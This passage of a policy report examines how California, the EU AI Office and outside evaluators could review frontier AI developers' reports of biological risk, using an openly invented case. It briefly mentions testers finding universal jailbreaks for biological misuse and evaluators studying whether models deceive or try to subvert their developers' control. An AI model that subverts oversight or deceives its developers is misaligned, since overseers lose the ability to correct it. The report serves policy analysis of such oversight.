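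They can also focus on the wrong activities. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the program had not made sure its inspections targeted the riskiest activities. It also found that the program was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw, some of which belonged to the CDC and the Department of Agriculture.

Laboratories that hold dangerous agents must register with the program, and an inspector can check a freezer against an inventory. Nobody can count a model's capabilities in the same way. The AI Office's powers come closest to the program's, while Cal OES has no equivalent.

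| System | Volume | What helped people use the reports | What went wrong | Main difference from AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | 4.6 million in fiscal 2023 | A database that thousands of investigators can search by name | Too many reports to read; few led to contact with the bank | AI reports are few, and many name no suspect |
| Substantial-risk notices on chemicals | At least 1,240 from 2019 to late 2021 | Publication, and databases that risk assessors use | Notices stopped reaching the public and were hard for staff to find | Findings on chemicals stay useful for much longer |
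| Select agent reports | 727 from 2004 to 2010 | Specialist reviewers who can inspect laboratories and stop work | A university hid an infection until outsiders requested records | Laboratories register and keep inventories |

### Can filing without a response do harm?

An unread report could be worse than no report if people assume that someone has read it. Legislators may think they have dealt with the danger and turn to other subjects. A company's safety staff may stop pressing their managers after the company has told the government. The AI Office may assume that CAISI has checked an American model, while CAISI assumes that the developer's own experts have. If something goes wrong, the developer can say that it told the authorities and nobody objected.

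Banks have behaved somewhat like this. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports. Banks had often continued to move money for customers they had already reported. This is not always a failure, because the police sometimes want a bank to keep an account open so that they can watch it. But a bank could also keep a profitable customer and assume that filing the report had met its obligations.

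The leak also shows that storing reports is risky. The reports were secret by law, but a senior FinCEN official gave them to a journalist and later went to prison for it. A leak of biological test results would be much more dangerous. EU model reports include samples of what models produced in these tests, usually unredacted. If nobody uses the samples, storing them creates a risk with no benefit. California's short statements are safer to store, but mainly because a specialist could learn so little from them.

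Supporters of reporting duties reply that a filing can be useful even if no official opens it. The first benefit is inside the company, where someone has to look into a risk before reporting it. Banks provide good evidence of this. The 19 institutions in the Bank Policy Institute's study reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or roughly 25 alerts for every report.

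SB 53 would produce this benefit less reliably than the EU code, because it lets developers decide whether their internal assessments cover biology, while the code requires every signatory to examine CBRN risk.

A report also shows what the company knew and when. According to Hoefer, a candid incident report could be as valuable to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Failing to file can also be evidence. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA had accused it of withholding information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that the chemical could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. Because DuPont had a duty to report, the EPA could bring a case without proving that PFOA had made anyone ill. FinCEN's $1.3 billion penalty against TD Bank in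 2024 was also based partly on the bank's failure to report suspicious transactions.

But the EPA obtained the DuPont evidence from a lawyer who was suing the company, and the penalty came 24 years after DuPont first had that evidence. A late penalty is better than nothing for people who drank contaminated water, and it may deter other companies, but it would be little comfort after a biological attack.

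The record's value also depends on what the law requires developers to disclose. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers do not have to disclose certain choices as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. If the invented developer reports its 40-person trial, the AI Office will learn the success rates but may not learn that the company considered recruiting 200 people and chose 40 to avoid delaying the release. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices to make them visible without dictating what developers choose.

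Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a broader argument from SB 53's supporters that disclosure can create the information future policy will need. Ziosi and colleagues describe the problem this is meant to solve, which is that governments may adopt bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Reports can supply the evidence for better rules only if someone eventually reads them together, and SB 53 does not require Cal OES to compare one quarter's summaries with the next.

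Suppose the invented developer mentions its trial in an internal-use summary and nobody opens it. Five months after release, someone uses the model to make people ill. The attorney general can then show that the company knew about the possible uplift and ask whether it followed its own safety framework. Investigators can find out which tasks the model helped with. But nobody asked for tighter safeguards during the six weeks before release, or warned DNA suppliers afterward.

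The reporting duty is therefore worth keeping even when agencies review reports poorly. Repealing it would remove the internal checks and the record without adding biological expertise to any agency. But the critics are right that an unread report does almost nothing for prevention. Governments can easily reduce the false reassurance if, each time a developer files, they state that receipt does not mean approval and say whether anyone has reviewed the biological results.

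### GovAI's remedy

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which GovAI published in September 2026, is about what should happen before and after a company files. It makes seven recommendations:

- require reports of near misses;
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to establish which AI agent did what;
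- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports;
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

A near-miss rule could cover some biological events that current laws leave out, such as a customer getting dangerous help from a model for weeks and then stopping. The select agent program suggests that specialists can handle about a hundred reports of this kind a year. Two people at Cal OES could not handle the reports if the definition of a near miss included every suspicious question about a virus. A sensible rule would require immediate notice of a few serious kinds of near miss and a quarterly list of the rest.

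Even this broader rule might not cover the invented finding. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. A trial in which novices work with harmless materials could not have hurt anyone, although its result shows that the model might help someone who wants to cause harm. Lawmakers would need to require reports of dangerous test results separately, as the chemical law does.

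Independent investigation would help when a developer's account is incomplete, or when the developer limits what outsiders may examine, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. Georgetown University's CSET had already proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. In a biological case, the investigators would need access to customers' conversations with the model, and they would need someone with a security clearance to check who those customers were.

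They would also need someone to have kept the conversations. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the account of the laboratory trial only because somebody had kept the transcripts and notebooks. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data may therefore be its most valuable one for biology. Preserving data is also fairly cheap, and it partly makes up for reports going unread, because an official who opens one a year late can still check what happened.

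The safe harbor is harder to judge. Banks are protected from lawsuits by customers whose transactions they report as suspicious, and they file enormous numbers of reports, but fear of penalties is at least as likely an explanation. AI companies have good reason to be cautious about what they disclose while California is suing OpenAI. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. But if protection covered the underlying misconduct as well as the act of reporting it, a developer could release a model it knew to be dangerous and escape punishment by filing promptly. It would be better to reduce penalties for late or imperfect reports but keep liability for the harm itself.

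Matias and Zhang also point out that no standards exist for AI incident reports, which makes lessons hard to share. Without common categories, one company might describe a bypassed biological safeguard as a jailbreak and another as a policy violation, and an official comparing the two reports might not realize that they were about the same weakness.

Of the recommendations, follow-up most directly answers the criticism that companies file reports and nobody responds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats follow-up as one of seven basic design choices, along with who receives the reports and how the government enforces the duty to file. SB 53 leaves decisions about follow-up almost entirely to Cal OES. Under GovAI's approach, a developer that reported a biological near miss would have to propose a fix, and someone would later check that it had made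 the change, so an official could not close the file just by confirming receipt.

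## Could outside experts supply what the agencies lack?

If a developer reported a biological near miss and promised a fix, someone would have to check that the fix worked. Neither Cal OES nor the EU AI Office is likely to hire every kind of specialist needed to evaluate biological risk reports. They could get help from a national testing institute, a national laboratory, an independent evaluator, or evaluators who work inside the AI companies. How useful these outsiders are to a small agency depends on who pays them, whether they have security clearances, how much of the developer's data they see, and whether the agency can act on their advice.

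### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-known government body with its own testers. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It began in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, and it can pay more than normal civil service salaries. But foreign specialists who have just moved to Britain may have to wait for a high security clearance.

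The institute has worked on biology for years, through joint tests with CAISI's predecessor and its own studies of novices and safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology task with an AI model as with the internet alone. Its testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions, in two models released six months apart. They needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. These findings are a year old, but they cover what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, both of which an official needs to know.

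Developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily. When Transformer compared it with the EU AI Office in autumn 2025, Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act, and the institute could not demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Still, developers have given it useful access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American institutes among its outside testers and said such testers had received early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. With such access, British testers might find the uplift in the invented case before release and could check whether it changed between versions.

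The EU AI Office has the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but few biologists. An agreement to share findings with British testers could help both sides, since a British finding could give the AI Office a reason to open its own evaluation. But a developer might share less with the British testers, who cannot punish it, if it expected their results to reach a regulator that can. Britain and the EU would have to tell developers in advance which findings they would pass on.

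California cannot afford to copy the British institute, whose annual budget is well over 100 times the amount proposed for Cal OES's work on SB 53. Cal OES would do better to ask CAISI or the institute for help with particular reports.

### National laboratories

The US Energy Department's laboratories have biologists with bench experience, the expertise CAISI seems to lack most. Many of these biologists also have clearances and secure places to work, and taxpayers already fund the laboratories. CAISI can involve laboratory staff in a test through the TRAINS taskforce and let them see the raw results.

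CSIS recommends that CAISI also use the international network of AI safety institutes when it tests biological design tools. This would bring in more specialists, but foreign testers could not see classified American material without special arrangements. A national laboratory is the better choice for questions about whether a weapons program has already solved a technical problem.

Cal OES has not made public any comparable arrangement. It could first approach Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal laboratory in California that has worked for decades on detecting biological threats. The two would need a contract that covers confidential filings, and negotiating it after a report arrives would probably use up the six weeks before the invented model's release.

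### Independent evaluators

SecureBio is the clearest example of an independent evaluator with biological expertise. It works for CAISI and the EU AI Office, and it can learn some things about a model without the developer's help. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of 542 prompts written by doctoral-level specialists. Some prompts cover the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse, and others cover ordinary biology, which they should answer. A third group covers risky research that SecureBio thinks should be open to verified researchers.

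SecureBio now repeats the test regularly on models from ten developers, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most scores stayed flat between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but in early November one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. That change could help biologists whose legitimate questions the model had been refusing. It also means that a report written for an agency at a model's release can soon be out of date.

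A refusal test cannot show how much a novice would gain from the answers, so an agency would still need the developer's trial data. Companies sometimes invite outsiders to examine harder questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 that included the feasibility of planning laboratory work. The agency would benefit most if it hired the evaluator itself and could share the whole file. The EU AI Office can do this under its CBRN contract and can also consult biosecurity specialists on its scientific panel.

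### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since autumn 2026, some outsiders have worked inside the companies. Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls within them.

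METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to keep information from competitors. But a government reader has to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a biological assessment were redacted in the same way, an official could not recalculate the result of a 40-person trial.

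Anthropic is also working with biologists. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, but both have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. SecureBio, the organization best placed to judge a biological finding, therefore sees less of the company than METR, which specializes in AI systems. METR has some experience with biology from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

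Accenture's work will include red-teaming models, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and testing safeguards. Its AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). One percent of either company's investment would pay for five more trials like that of Hong and colleagues. Anthropic has not said how much of the money will go to biology.

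OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors, none of which will focus on biology:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test its monitoring.
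- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the program gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

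Two of Transluce's other terms would matter a great deal in biology. Its complete findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even a result like the invented one. The announced terms do not provide for a report to any government. SB 53's whistleblower protection might not help either, because it covers a developer's employees, and Transluce's staff do not work for OpenAI.

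### Auditors, verifiers and government evaluators

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, extends outside scrutiny to more companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

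A company could probably keep this promise without letting a biologist see anything. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The task force could close this loophole by asking each company to name the auditor who will examine its biological tests and the federal office that will receive the result.

California now has AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, as well as SB 813, its framework for independent verification organizations. The Governor has told agencies to put both into effect quickly. His office's summary of AB 1405 mentions standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, but not for their scientific competence. An honest and independent software auditor could still miss a badly chosen comparison group. California could require any organization that verifies claims about biological risk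 to use a biologist with bench experience and a statistician.

Congress may go further. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR's staff, they would work for a government that could act on their findings, and those with clearances could compare the findings with intelligence. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would increase demand for people who can judge biological results, so Congress would need to fund biologists as well as AI engineers.

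| Source of expertise | Who pays | Clearance | Access to raw results | Can the agency act on the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National testing institute | Taxpayers | Probably some staff | Full access to its own tests; a developer's tests only by agreement | Yes for its own government, within that government's powers; others need permission to use the findings |
| National laboratories | Taxpayers | Many staff | Through CAISI or a contract | Yes for CAISI; Cal OES would need an agreement |
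| Independent evaluators | Governments, donors or developers | Depends on the evaluator | Whatever the developer or agency shares | Yes, if the agency hires them |
| Embedded evaluators | Developers or the evaluators' own funders | No known requirement | Broad for METR at Anthropic, selective at OpenAI | Only if the evaluator publishes or may tell the agency |

### Too few experts, with too many clients

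Government agencies and AI developers hire from the same group of experts. Three contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues now work at Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively. Staff have also moved in both directions between the British institute and the EU AI Office. If every agency, auditor and developer tries to hire from this group, the agencies will often fail to get the people they need.

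That is a serious problem for machine learning specialists and for people who know both biology and AI. It is less serious for bench biologists and trial statisticians, because universities and hospitals employ many of them, and most could learn to read an uplift trial fairly quickly. If five developers each released six models a year, and a biologist and a statistician each spent three days on every model, the work would take 180 working days a year, less than one full-time job. The agencies' main difficulty would be getting the right person in the right week, so they should pay several specialists to be on call.

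Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners.

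METR has some protection against financial pressure. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is not taking money from OpenAI for its pilot either. But an evaluator that refuses payment still needs access, and may soften a criticism to be invited back. Gyges is right that a government should not treat such an evaluator as a regulator. The government can still use the evaluator's evidence, as it uses the developer's, and ask someone else to check the conclusion.

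SecureBio may have a conflict of interest, because it advises CAISI and the EU AI Office and also evaluates Anthropic. Its experience with all three should make it better at the work, but it should not be the only reviewer of an Anthropic report or of a test it wrote itself. An agency could require advisers to disclose their clients, and it could keep a second biologist on call who has no clients in the industry. Public money would help pay for that. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, though governments should be wary of letting a company design its own oversight.

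The third objection is that every additional reader could leak dangerous information. This is a good reason to limit what each person sees. A statistician can judge the invented trial from the size of each group, the success rates and the scoring rules, without knowing which biological task the participants attempted. The biologist needs to know the task but can read the details in a secure room, at the agency or the developer's office, without taking a copy. An intelligence analyst can check a suspicious customer's name without seeing any laboratory protocol. With these limits, the agency might expose less of the hazardous material to three specialists than it would by emailing the whole report to one generalist.

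### What an agency must keep for itself

An outside expert can tell Cal OES that a result is worrying, but only Cal OES can decide to warn the FBI on the state's behalf. Similarly, outside experts can advise the EU AI Office, but only the office can decide to demand a developer's data. Each recipient therefore needs someone on its own staff who can recognize an urgent report and knows whom to call. This person need not be a virologist. At Cal OES, the AI science advisor could fill this role if the office authorized the advisor to send confidential reports to outside specialists.

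In the invented case, that person should call a statistician after reading the phrase "no statistically significant uplift", and should do so the same day because of the plan to publish the model's weights. The agency would need signed contracts, confidentiality agreements and current telephone numbers by then. It would also need a deputy who can do the same job, because a 24-hour warning could arrive while the first person is on vacation.
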